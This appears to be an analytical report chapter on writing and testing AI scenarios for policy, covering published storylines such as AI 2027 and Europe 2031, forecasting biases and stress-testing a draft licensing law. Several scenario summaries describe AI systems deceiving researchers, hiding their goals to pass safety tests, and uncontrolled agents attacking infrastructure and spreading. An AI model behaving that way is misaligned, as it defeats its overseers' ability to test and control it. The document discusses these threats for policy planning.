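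Some of the Centre's scenarios had similar early years, so the writers reused the same opening until a distinctive event separated them. The Centre's figures show the overlap. The largest training runs start by growing 3.25 times a year in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, compared with 2.5 times in the Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, and the estimates of how far AI automates research are alike in Diplomacy and Arms Race until 2027. (The Centre derived these numbers largely from the stories, so they illustrate the stories and cannot test them.)

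When scenarios share an opening, readers can see which event to watch for. Sharing openings also means that ten endings follow from at most five openings, so the scenarios differ much more about the end of the decade than about the next year or two. For example, both endings of the Plateau start with progress levelling off by late 2026, so one wrong guess about that year would undermine them both.

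The first draft of the arms race scenario ended in open conflict. Reviewers' comments led the Centre to add a second ending, a long standoff, and it kept both because it judged that the difference mattered for policy. In *Hot War*, the open-conflict ending, an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains and slows the growth of training runs. A government expecting that would secure its chip supplies, while one expecting a standoff would want to maintain relations with both sides for decades.

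None of the Centre's nine yes-or-no questions is about war, so the same answers fit both endings. The first draft had turned a state of one driver, rivalry, into a forecast of war, its worst consequence. The Centre missed this until outsiders noticed it. Later changes received less scrutiny. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, the Centre updated the Take-off ending to include a wider spread of developers, but the structured sessions with experts had already ended.

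### Three detailed stories

Other teams put their effort into one long narrative. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. The group offered it as its best guess, drawing on trends, wargames and comments from experts. In the story, AI companies automate their own research during 2027, with China close behind the United States. Researchers find signs that their most advanced model is deceiving them, and a small committee decides whether to slow down. The story branches only at this decision, and the speed of progress and the race are the same in both versions. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the two results as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

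The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the group thinks it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and the world uses the time to solve alignment and spread power more widely. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a revision from *AI 2027*, in which it arrives by the end of 2027. Even with the delay, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. When accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, attacked the plan, Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

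*AI 2040* describes a desired future, by the definitions used for scenario sets. The official can use it to list what a deal would require, but not to find out whether governments would sign one. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) cover some of what the scenario leaves out in their interview with Kokotajlo, which goes through the most likely alternatives to Plan A, both good and disastrous.

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) tells a story of decline through two fictional characters. In 2027 a freely available AI model sets off a wave of ransomware attacks, which eases only when the United States and China both ban open frontier models. In 2029 the US government rations AI computing power by country, halving the amount most of Europe can get from American cloud companies. By 2031 the White House wants control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole AI industry depends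 on. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China, or decline on its own.

The main story of *Europe 2031* has no branches. An epilogue from 2034 looks back at what Europe could have done, and a separate summary makes five recommendations, beginning with enormous investment in computing, partly through American providers. The scenario holds fixed the assumptions that AI matches or exceeds the industrial revolution within years and that the leading models are decisive. *Europe 2031* says that it is "not meant to be a prediction" and that it tries to be internally consistent and technically sound. It also says openly that it aims to shake the continent into action.

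These works are less independent than they look. Daan Juijn co-wrote both the Centre's stories and *Europe 2031*. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the experts who commented on the Centre's drafts, and *Europe 2031* thanks Kokotajlo and calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but readers should not count the race between the United States and China, which appears in all of these works, as several separate judgements.

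### What detail is good for

The AI Futures Project wanted to work out events step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. This forces writers to notice gaps, because every event needs a cause, and it lets readers notice them too. One reader who admired *AI 2040* listed political assumptions it leaves unstated. American leaders seem to have accepted by 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence, and the story never considers that the government might take over the AI companies. The reader could not have found these gaps in a one-line summary saying that two governments reach a deal.

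Someone commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* also noticed a footnote saying that the world economy grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This is presumably a mistake for 200 times, or about 70 per cent a year for ten years (1.7¹⁰ ≈ 202). The introduction to Kokotajlo's interview describes growth as "roughly doubling every year". If that means the economy doubles each year, it would be 1,024 times larger after ten years (2¹⁰), so growth must be slower than that for part of the decade if the total is 200 times. A scenario described only as "rapid growth" could not be checked in this way.

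Dated events also let people compare a storyline with what happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so somebody else should check its predictions, and checking all the dated claims would be more informative than citing a few successes. The opening of *Europe 2031* doesn't test its predictions, because the first year and a half it covers had already happened when it was published.

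The last argument for detail is that people read it. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, J. D. Vance. A commenter under Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026), a forum post about the new scenario, still struggled to see whom such projects are for. *Europe 2031*, though, seems to have found its audience. Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* (2026) reports from closed-door meetings that within weeks, discussion had moved from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get access to the best American models at any cost. This is one person's impression, but it comes from a critic with no reason to flatter the authors.

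### A buried chain of assumptions

That influence is what worries Kaltheuner, who argues that the story buries the assumptions behind its recommendations. Kaltheuner digs out five.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy within years | People and businesses adopt it slowly and unevenly |
| The leading models keep a real and lasting lead | Others keep catching up: the average gap has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months, by the research group Epoch AI's measure |
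| The lead enriches the companies that hold it and their home country | Models become interchangeable and sell on price |
| Countries that only use the leading models also gain | The suppliers take most of the gain, or cheaper models do the job well enough |
| Europe can play a key role in robotics and industrial AI | American firms already compete there, and own the computing that European rivals would run on |

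One event in the story protects several of these assumptions. Washington and Beijing ban open models, so Europe loses its main alternative to American suppliers. Kaltheuner calls the ban a plot device and doubts that China would give up its most effective competitive tool. Nobody could recall the models already published, either. In a scenario set, access to models would be a driver, but the authors fixed its state halfway through the story without showing readers what happens if open models stay available.

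The second charge is that *Europe 2031* shows in detail what happens if Europe fails to act, but not what happens if it acts on assumptions that turn out to be false. By Kaltheuner's figures, Europe would need about 55 gigawatts to host 15 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2031, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use roughly 480 terawatt-hours a year (55 gigawatts × 8,760 hours), more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024. If the best models become cheap and plentiful, Europe will have paid a great deal for access that anyone can have.

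Most of this seems right, but Kaltheuner overstates it by insisting that all the premises must hold. Europe could depend on American models even if the companies that make them lose money, so the third premise is not essential. Retraining displaced workers, which *Europe 2031* also recommends, makes sense with or without open models. The computing programme, however, relies on most of the premises, so small doubts about each one add up to a larger doubt about the programme.

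*Europe 2031* does not appear to have answered Kaltheuner directly. The project's question-and-answer page says that it does not mean to hide from criticism behind fiction, that it almost certainly got things wrong, and that it concentrated on sovereignty because Europe needs leverage before it can reduce any of AI's risks. This explains the narrow subject but not the missing costs. It also leaves open the objection of Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, that Europe should not copy the American model of giant cloud companies and huge autonomous systems because of the consequences for safety. Half a page of assumptions at the front, like the Centre's baseline lists, would have made both objections easier to debate.

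### When people react

Storylines about AI also tend to underestimate people's response to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this case against scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems take over more and more roles until humans have no influence. In these scenarios, each loss only makes the next more likely, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But past technologies met organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and threshing machines were broken in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI.

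Expectations can affect what happens, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. In what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", the expectation of superintelligence causes an upheaval before the technology exists. The upheaval could speed up the technology's development, redirect it, or stop it. Which future follows would then depend on strikes, elections and panics as well as on training runs.

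Jedlička does not aim this criticism at *AI 2027*, and thinks its race between two powers may be closer to reality than a uniform global decline. He acknowledges that the article does not provide a full procedure for building scenarios, but the point is still useful for anyone drafting one. The Centre had dropped public backlash from its list of drivers, but its writers brought it back in *Decentralised Mayhem*, where the hacking leads to protests in major capitals and governments ban the open publication of large models. People also react to the published stories themselves. If *Europe 2031* persuades governments to change course and the decline never comes, the scenario may have been wrong, or the change of course may have prevented the decline.

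In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) fear that popular narratives leave governments with fewer options. They compare three manifesto-style texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants the means to halt AI worldwide. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, wants affected communities to decide what gets built. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text presents the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. They would prefer governments to run small trials, watch the results and revise their rules.

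The evidence for an effect on policy is thin. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text per group and acknowledge not knowing how such ideas reach policymakers. They also count a warning of the form "this will happen unless we act" as deterministic, which would make most useful warnings deterministic. The narrower claim that each text offers a single way out holds up better, and it is also largely true of *AI 2040* and *Europe 2031*.

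People who fear extinction object that governments cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that governments should treat worst cases as hypotheses to test and debate. They point to nuclear regulators, who combine long-term risk models with lessons from accidents, but concede that the comparison may fail because an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance. The official can write better storylines without settling this dispute, since both sides would gain from seeing where a story could have gone differently.

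### A second cause and a second outcome

A writer can find many of these places by writing down, for each main event in the draft, another cause that could bring it about and another outcome that could follow. Von Thun in effect did this for the ending of *Europe 2031* in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*. In von Thun's counter-story, Europe is also ruined by 2031, but because it subsidised American data centres and then the bubble burst. The table does the same for that ending and three other events. The alternatives are invented, except for von Thun's cause and the Centre's standoff.

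| Event | Cause in the story | Second cause | Outcome in the story | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese governments back rival AI projects | AI starts to speed up its own development | Each overestimates the other's programme | War | A long standoff |
| Criminals use AI for mass hacking | A collective strips the safeguards from a published model | Thieves steal a closed model | Governments ban open publication | Defenders use the same AI to repair their software |
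| Europe's supply of AI computing halves | The United States rations it in a shortage | Investors withdraw and data centres close | European growth falls far behind | Firms manage with smaller models |
| Europe depends on foreign powers by 2031 | It built too little leverage | It subsidised American data centres before a crash | Three bad options | Suppliers compete and the terms improve |

An alternative should get its own branch if it would change the decision. In the second row, the licensing authority could have prevented the hacking by refusing permission to publish, but only if the criminals used a published model. If they stole a closed one, the authority should have made tight security a condition of the licence. The official needs both versions. In the first row, the second cause probably makes no difference to a licensing law, so one sentence about it is enough.

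The writer can't write out every possibility the check reveals, because even six events with two outcomes each give 2⁶ = 64 paths. The writer can instead keep one main path, mark the two or three places where a different outcome would call for a different policy, and write a short alternative for each. A writer who can't think of a second cause for an event can ask someone who dislikes the story to suggest one.

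## What detailed stories do to judgement

Detail lets readers check a storyline, but it also makes the storyline less likely to come true. Suppose the official's story about an openly published AI model has ten steps, from parliament passing the licensing law to copies of the model spreading abroad. If each step is 90 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. For the whole story to be 90 per cent likely, each step would have to be about 99 per cent likely.

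The end state can be more likely than the story, because the world might get there another way. If there is a 60 per cent chance that anyone can get the most capable models in 2030, the official's story accounts for 35 of those percentage points and other stories for the remaining 25. Readers often mistakenly think a story with a convincing cause is more likely than its ending.

### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

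Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

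The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the statement for another group to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57 per cent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Expertise didn't help much either. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91 per cent judged an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one.

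Other experiments come closer to scenario planning. One group estimated the chance of an outcome, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a cause. Students answered the flood question in the table below. The other two questions went to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

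| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

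Forecasters asked about an invasion followed by a break in relations thought it more than three times as likely as other forecasters thought a break for any reason. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. Someone who reads a single published scenario is in the same position. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause had already happened than to judge how likely both are together. A break in relations would seem quite likely after an invasion, and this raises the estimate for the two together, even though the invasion itself was improbable.

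Adding a motive has the same effect. Students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman convicted of smuggling by how likely they were. Those who read that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked the killing higher than those who read no motive. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader. In the official's story, a company publishes its model because it earns money by selling computing power, a motive that seems to meet all three conditions. Storylines need such motives to make sense, so a well-written storyline will probably convince readers more than it should.

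Stories also make it easy to underestimate the chance of failure when a plan could fail in many ways. Barnett and Scher's National Project, for example, would have about a 52 per cent chance of failing if each of its seven possible failures had an independent 10 per cent chance, though a story about any one of them would seem unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of judging how likely something is.

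### The case against detailed energy scenarios

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith applied these findings to long-range scenarios of energy use and carbon dioxide emissions. Morgan summarizes the argument in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future* (2010). Added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. Planners publish several storylines to widen readers' view of the future, but Morgan and Keith argued that readers often end up overconfident and underestimate the range of possible outcomes.

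The ranges people give for uncertain quantities are too narrow to begin with. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a set of workshop notes, summarises laboratory studies in which people estimated quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value should fall outside a person's 98 per cent range 2 per cent of the time, but in these studies it fell outside between 5 and 50 per cent of the time. Between 1960 and 1980, forecasters published many estimates of how much energy the United States would use in 2000, and even those with fairly wide ranges missed the actual figure.

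Morgan adds that hardly anyone used most of the detail in the IPCC's emissions storylines, since most climate modellers only needed plausible paths for emissions. He was also troubled that Larry Gregory, a supporter of scenarios, recommended them as a way to win acceptance for a forecast and commit clients to the actions described. Campaigners may want a story to have that effect, but an official using it to judge a risk should be wary.

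Morgan's main alternative is *bounding analysis*. Analysts choose the quantity that matters for the decision, then list everything that could make it high and everything that could make it low. Critics revise the lists repeatedly, and the analysts use them to set an upper and a lower bound. Schweizer did this for American electricity demand in 2050. In her high case the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year for 40 years, reaching 3.7 times its starting size (1.033⁴⁰), and in her low case it grows by 1.8 per cent a year and doubles (1.018⁴⁰). She also varied how quickly the electricity needed per dollar of output falls, and made rough estimates for electric vehicles, air conditioning, desalination and several other uses.

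Morgan also recommends using a detailed model only while it is believable, then switching to rough estimates, and finally to bounds. He would not trust an economic model of the whole world for more than a decade or two. Another option is to start from the outcomes people care about most and ask what would have to happen to produce them. Morgan and others tried to get groups working on the 2000 American climate assessment to do this, but those without much analytical experience were uncomfortable with it.

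The official could apply bounding analysis to the number of organisations able to run the most capable models in 2030. The official might list publication, theft and cheaper training as reasons for a high number, and rising costs, export controls and mergers as reasons for a low one. The bounds would show how many organisations the authority might have to license, but the official would also need a storyline to work out when a temporary rule would still come in time.

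Morgan and Keith's argument is strongest against a single story. It less clearly applies to a set of contrasting stories, because the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments judged short statements rather than comparing several futures. One question for participants in the workshop notes is whether the concerns about scenarios are "overblown". Experiments on scenario exercises provide some evidence on both sides.

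### Do scenario exercises widen people's estimates?

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two earlier experiments that reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures on a business issue of their choice, such as a firm's market share, and to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. Their ranges were wider after a scenario exercise, but there was no control group, so some of the widening may have come from answering the same questions twice. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

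In research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on how well political experts forecast, Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 per cent beforehand, but those for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average afterwards. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

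LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, but reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was stronger for specialists in the subject than for non-specialists. It was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of no change. Adding detail inflated the probabilities further. Open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. This is awkward for scenario planners, because foxes are usually the better forecasters and seem the obvious people to invite to a workshop.

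Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising on real decisions at a state transport department and an ocean port in the United States. The experts came from freight companies, government agencies and other organisations, and they assessed investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They said whether the department or port should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, again after spending a morning on one scenario that the researchers assigned at random, and finally after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

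At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 at the end, on a scale where 1 means certainty, but 70 per cent of the individual judgements had changed. In the morning, each group worked with a single scenario. When an expert's group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the judgements that changed became more favourable, and when the group found it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. An expert who had drawn a different scenario might well have given the port different advice. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements that morning, compared with 71 per cent for all experts.

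In a third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how flexibly to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of their answers favoured the least flexible option, committing to specific projects. After they had seen several scenarios, this fell to 50 per cent. This is encouraging for planners, who often need a policy they can change more than an accurate forecast. But none of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect.

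### Asking for a surprise

In September 2025 Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues published *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, which reports an experiment on one step of the two-axis method. In the standard procedure, participants draw diagrams of linked causes and then give each diagram "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. The researchers suspected that people take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable" and stay close to what they already know, so they proposed asking for surprising outcomes instead.

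The participants were 264 people with university degrees, recruited through a website and given a short training session. Each saw a diagram about monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and another about British house prices. One of the two diagrams was simple, and the other was complex, with more causes and links. Participants were told that in August 2021 there were 2,989 deaths and the median house price was £264,244. They then gave a low and a high value for deaths six months later and for house prices a year later. One group had to give surprising values, another plausible values and the third probable values. The table shows the average low and high values.

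| Values requested | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £191,525 to £365,776 | £190,830 to £403,449 | 1,138 to 41,095 | 2,490 to 12,610 |
| Plausible | £215,673 to £315,797 | £227,883 to £310,740 | 1,661 to 5,693 | 1,274 to 12,012 |
| Probable | £232,517 to £298,930 | £230,608 to £315,986 | 1,531 to 6,654 | 1,453 to 6,625 |

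(Derbyshire and colleagues label these figures as distances from the August 2021 values. But the ranges they report equal the high figure minus the low one, which makes sense only if the figures are the estimates themselves.)

Changing the word made a large difference for house prices. Averaged across the simple and complex versions, the surprising range was about £193,000 wide, compared with £91,000 for the plausible range and £76,000 for the probable one. The result for deaths is much less certain. With the simple diagram, the surprising range was about ten times as wide as the plausible one, but the answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses probably account for most of the difference. With the complex diagram, the surprising range was slightly narrower than the plausible one.

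The evidence that people treat "plausible" and "probable" alike is also mixed. For deaths, the difference between the two ranges could easily be due to chance. For house prices, the plausible range was a little wider, and the difference was significant by the researchers' test. Still, asking for "plausible" values seems to broaden people's thinking less than scenario planners have hoped. The diagram's complexity had no detectable effect on the width of the ranges, so a team should not expect extra boxes and arrows to broaden its members' thinking.

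Part of the main result comes from people following instructions, since anyone asked for a surprising number will try to give one. Derbyshire and colleagues measured only how wide the ranges were, so we can't tell whether the participants came to expect surprises or whether the wider ranges were better. The participants were also non-experts who worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise may involve days of discussion. Still, changing one word is easy. The official could ask colleagues for a surprisingly high and a surprisingly low number of organisations running the most capable models in 2030, then ask what could lead to each.

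### Why the results differ

Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, Tetlock measured the probabilities given to events, and Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in a recommendation. A planner might become much less sure how much freight a port will handle in 30 years but stay just as confident that the port needs a better railway, because the railway is useful in every scenario.

The same effect may explain both Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results. Imagining an unfamiliar future makes it seem more likely, which helps people whose ranges are too narrow but harms those whose probabilities were already reasonable. Schoemaker similarly suggested that scenarios may work by using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. If so, a team should check how narrow its members' ranges are before trying to widen them.

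The number of stories matters too. A single story tends to shift judgements towards the outcome it describes, as it did on the morning of the port workshop. Several contrasting stories shift different people's judgements in different directions, which may be why average confidence hardly changed. If every story in a set includes a race between the United States and China, the set would presumably make readers think a race more likely, just as a single story would.

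The experiments also differ in whether people read a story or made one up. Tetlock's experts imagined futures for themselves, while Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters read a single sentence. Writers have to find a cause for every event and may come across alternatives in doing so, but the effort might make them more attached to their story. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which effect is stronger.

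When people judge each possible outcome separately, their probabilities can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose an adviser sees a 50 per cent chance that anyone can get the most capable models in 2030 and a 50 per cent chance that only a few firms can. An official then asks about three ways the models could become available to anyone, counting only whichever happens first: a developer publishes one, thieves steal one, or training becomes cheap. The adviser gives each a 25 per cent chance. These add up to 75 per cent, and adding the 50 per cent for a few firms brings the total to 125 per cent.

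Dividing every estimate by 1.25 brings the total back to 100 per cent, but leaves the chance that anyone can get the models at 60 per cent instead of 50. The adviser has learned nothing new, and the increase comes from splitting one side into three parts while leaving the other whole. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts faced their errors, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. An official who wants probabilities should therefore ask about the whole before the parts, and require the parts to add up to it.

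### From students and transport planners to AI policy

Professionals make the basic errors too. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and University of California, San Diego, students to estimate ranges for facts about both the IT industry and the university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. Given this result and those for the physicians, the forecasters in Istanbul and Tetlock's political experts, people who work on AI policy are unlikely to be immune.

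The size of the effects is harder to predict. A story may have more influence on AI policy than on transport planning, because planners know from experience what a railway does, while nobody has yet run a licensing authority for highly capable AI. But many people in debates about AI already hold firm views, and in the port workshop the experts who were certain beforehand changed their minds least. Published AI storylines such as *AI 2027* are far longer than anything Tversky and Kahneman used. Tetlock's results suggest that the extra detail would make the errors worse, but he didn't test stories of that length. Phadnis and colleagues did not establish how long the effects of a scenario last, which matters if a minister reads a story months before making a decision.

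*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a study that Tetlock (2025) lists among his publications, is closer in subject. It concerns how people change their minds when they debate people who disagree with them, which differs from reading a storyline alone.

A large department could test its storyline before using it. A randomly chosen half of a group of colleagues would read the full story and estimate the chance that all of it comes true. The other half would see only the end state and estimate the chance of that. The first group's estimates should be lower, so if they are clearly higher, the detail has misled people. Everyone would then list other ways the same end state could come about. If those who read the story list fewer, that would support Morgan and Keith's claim that detail makes alternatives harder to think of, and the department should circulate the story only with some of those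 alternatives attached.

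## Using, testing and revising a scenario set

The official now has a draft licensing law and wants to know where it would fail. The British government's 2026 scenarios will serve, so new ones aren't needed. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises: working backwards from a future the government wants, testing a policy against each scenario, and asking how a sudden shock would disrupt it. The second, stress testing, suits a draft law best.

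### The stress test, step by step

The official first writes down the assumptions behind the law as statements that could turn out false: the developers of the most capable models are few enough to license, they will obey a British authority, Britain can withstand the consequences of refusing one of them a licence, and tests before release will show whether a model is dangerous.

The official then takes each scenario in turn, accepts everything in it as true, and asks which assumption fails first. The results in the last column are the official's judgements.

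| Scenario | What the authority faces in 2030 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The AI market has recovered from a crash in 2028, and defences mostly keep up with attackers | Works, with little to do |
| Open Frontier | There are many developers, and Western rules carry little weight over the leading Chinese models | Fails: too many developers, and some won't obey |
| Augmented Growth | Several American companies lead, and allies share safety standards | Works |
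| Transformation Economy | Nearly everyone relies on two American companies, and access can depend on political alignment | Fails: Britain can't afford to refuse a licence |
| Take-Off | An American public-private partnership controls the best system, which hides its goals | Fails: a dangerous system passes the tests |

The three failures have different causes, so the law needs three amendments. For Open Frontier, it could put duties on companies that run models for British customers, whoever built the models. For Transformation Economy, it needs penalties short of refusal, such as a ban on one use. For Take-Off, the authority would have to keep testing after release and negotiate access to systems that developers use internally. In that scenario, the public only gets models about six months behind the best, so an authority that waited for release would always be testing old ones.

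The official runs the amended law through all five scenarios again. Duties on hosting companies don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and the US government may refuse access. The official records both as failures the law cannot prevent, so that police and diplomats can plan for them.

The test can find only the failures that occur in the set's scenarios. Open Frontier is the only scenario with an access score above 3, and it has the lowest capability score. The set therefore has no scenario in which very capable models are available to everyone, the combination where licensing did worst in the official's own 16-cell table. The official can fill this gap by adding a shock to a scenario. The office suggests three kinds: a policy that everyone expected to work fails, a trend stops, or something happens that nobody expected. For example, the official could take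 Augmented Growth and suppose that thieves publish the best American model in 2029.

Users can also narrow a finished set. The Department of Health and Social Care tested its plans against only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed highly capable AI and asked how the health service would use it, which is a reasonable question. But the two scenarios it dropped are the only ones with adoption scores below 4, and one of them is the only scenario with widely available frontier models. Without Slow Burn, the department did not test its plans against a future in which AI improves slowly and hospitals make little use of it.

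### Signs of which future is arriving

The last step is to name the signs that would show which scenario is unfolding. A sign is useful only if it differs between scenarios. AI writes all or nearly all code in four of the five scenarios and has a substantial advantage over human programmers in the fifth, so tracking AI's share of new code would hardly help the official tell the scenarios apart. The delay before an open model matches the best closed one is more informative. The office puts it at about three months now. In Transformation Economy it is around 18 months, while in Open Frontier the performance gap between open and closed models has narrowed significantly.

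The strength of a sign is a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(sign if A is coming) ÷ P(sign if B is coming).

Suppose the official thinks a delay of under three months at the end of 2027 is 80 per cent likely if the world is heading for Open Frontier and 20 per cent likely if it is heading for Transformation Economy. Seeing such a delay would multiply the odds of Open Frontier against Transformation Economy by four, whatever they were before.

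The sign also has to come early enough and lead to an action. The authority takes two years to set up, so a sign that appears in 2029 comes too late for 2030. The instruction "If the delay is still under three months at the end of 2027, begin drafting duties for hosting companies" is usable because it gives a threshold, a date and a response, all of which "monitor open models" lacks.

### Judging whole strategies

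Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, proposes judging strategies for AI governance in a similar way. It starts from the poor record of AI forecasts. According to one analysis, predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, skilled forecasters and subject specialists debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without their views converging.

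A strategist would combine a few drivers into scenarios. For example, three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine scenarios, few enough to reason through by hand. The strategist would then judge the strategy within each scenario against a set of *threat models*, which describe how a catastrophe could come about, and a set of *theories of victory*, which describe how the world could avoid one.

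The proposal keeps drivers together where possible, for the same reason that a storyline should not rest on one driver. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield chose drivers with 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so they mostly judged the law against one driver at a time. Convergence Analysis points out that this can miss combined effects. For example, a later arrival of AGI may look better when considered alone, but an earlier arrival might be preferable if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

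A theory of victory should also describe an outcome that lasts. A 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year compounds to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. By this standard, a licensing authority that holds the yearly risk steady only gains time, which may still be worth having.

Convergence Analysis reviews methods but does not test a full strategy with them. Its criteria are also too narrow for officials, who have to address cyberattacks and job losses as well as the risk of extinction. The most useful suggestion may be to use the scenarios to choose what to forecast. Forecasters don't need to work out which scenario is more likely if a policy works in all of them. When it works in only some, they should focus on what distinguishes those from the rest.

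### What players learn in a crisis game

A stress test on paper finds only the failures its authors can imagine. RAND's Infinite Potential games bring in other people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a session in which 10 to 16 players meet for two hours without preparing. In this version they play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They discuss how to respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, then do so again in a second turn after the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. A notetaker records which judgements they struggled with and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

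In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading worldwide. In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would call for military preparations against it, whereas a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and the United States could hardly do both. They wanted ways to trace an attack quickly, shut down particular systems and talk to Beijing. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

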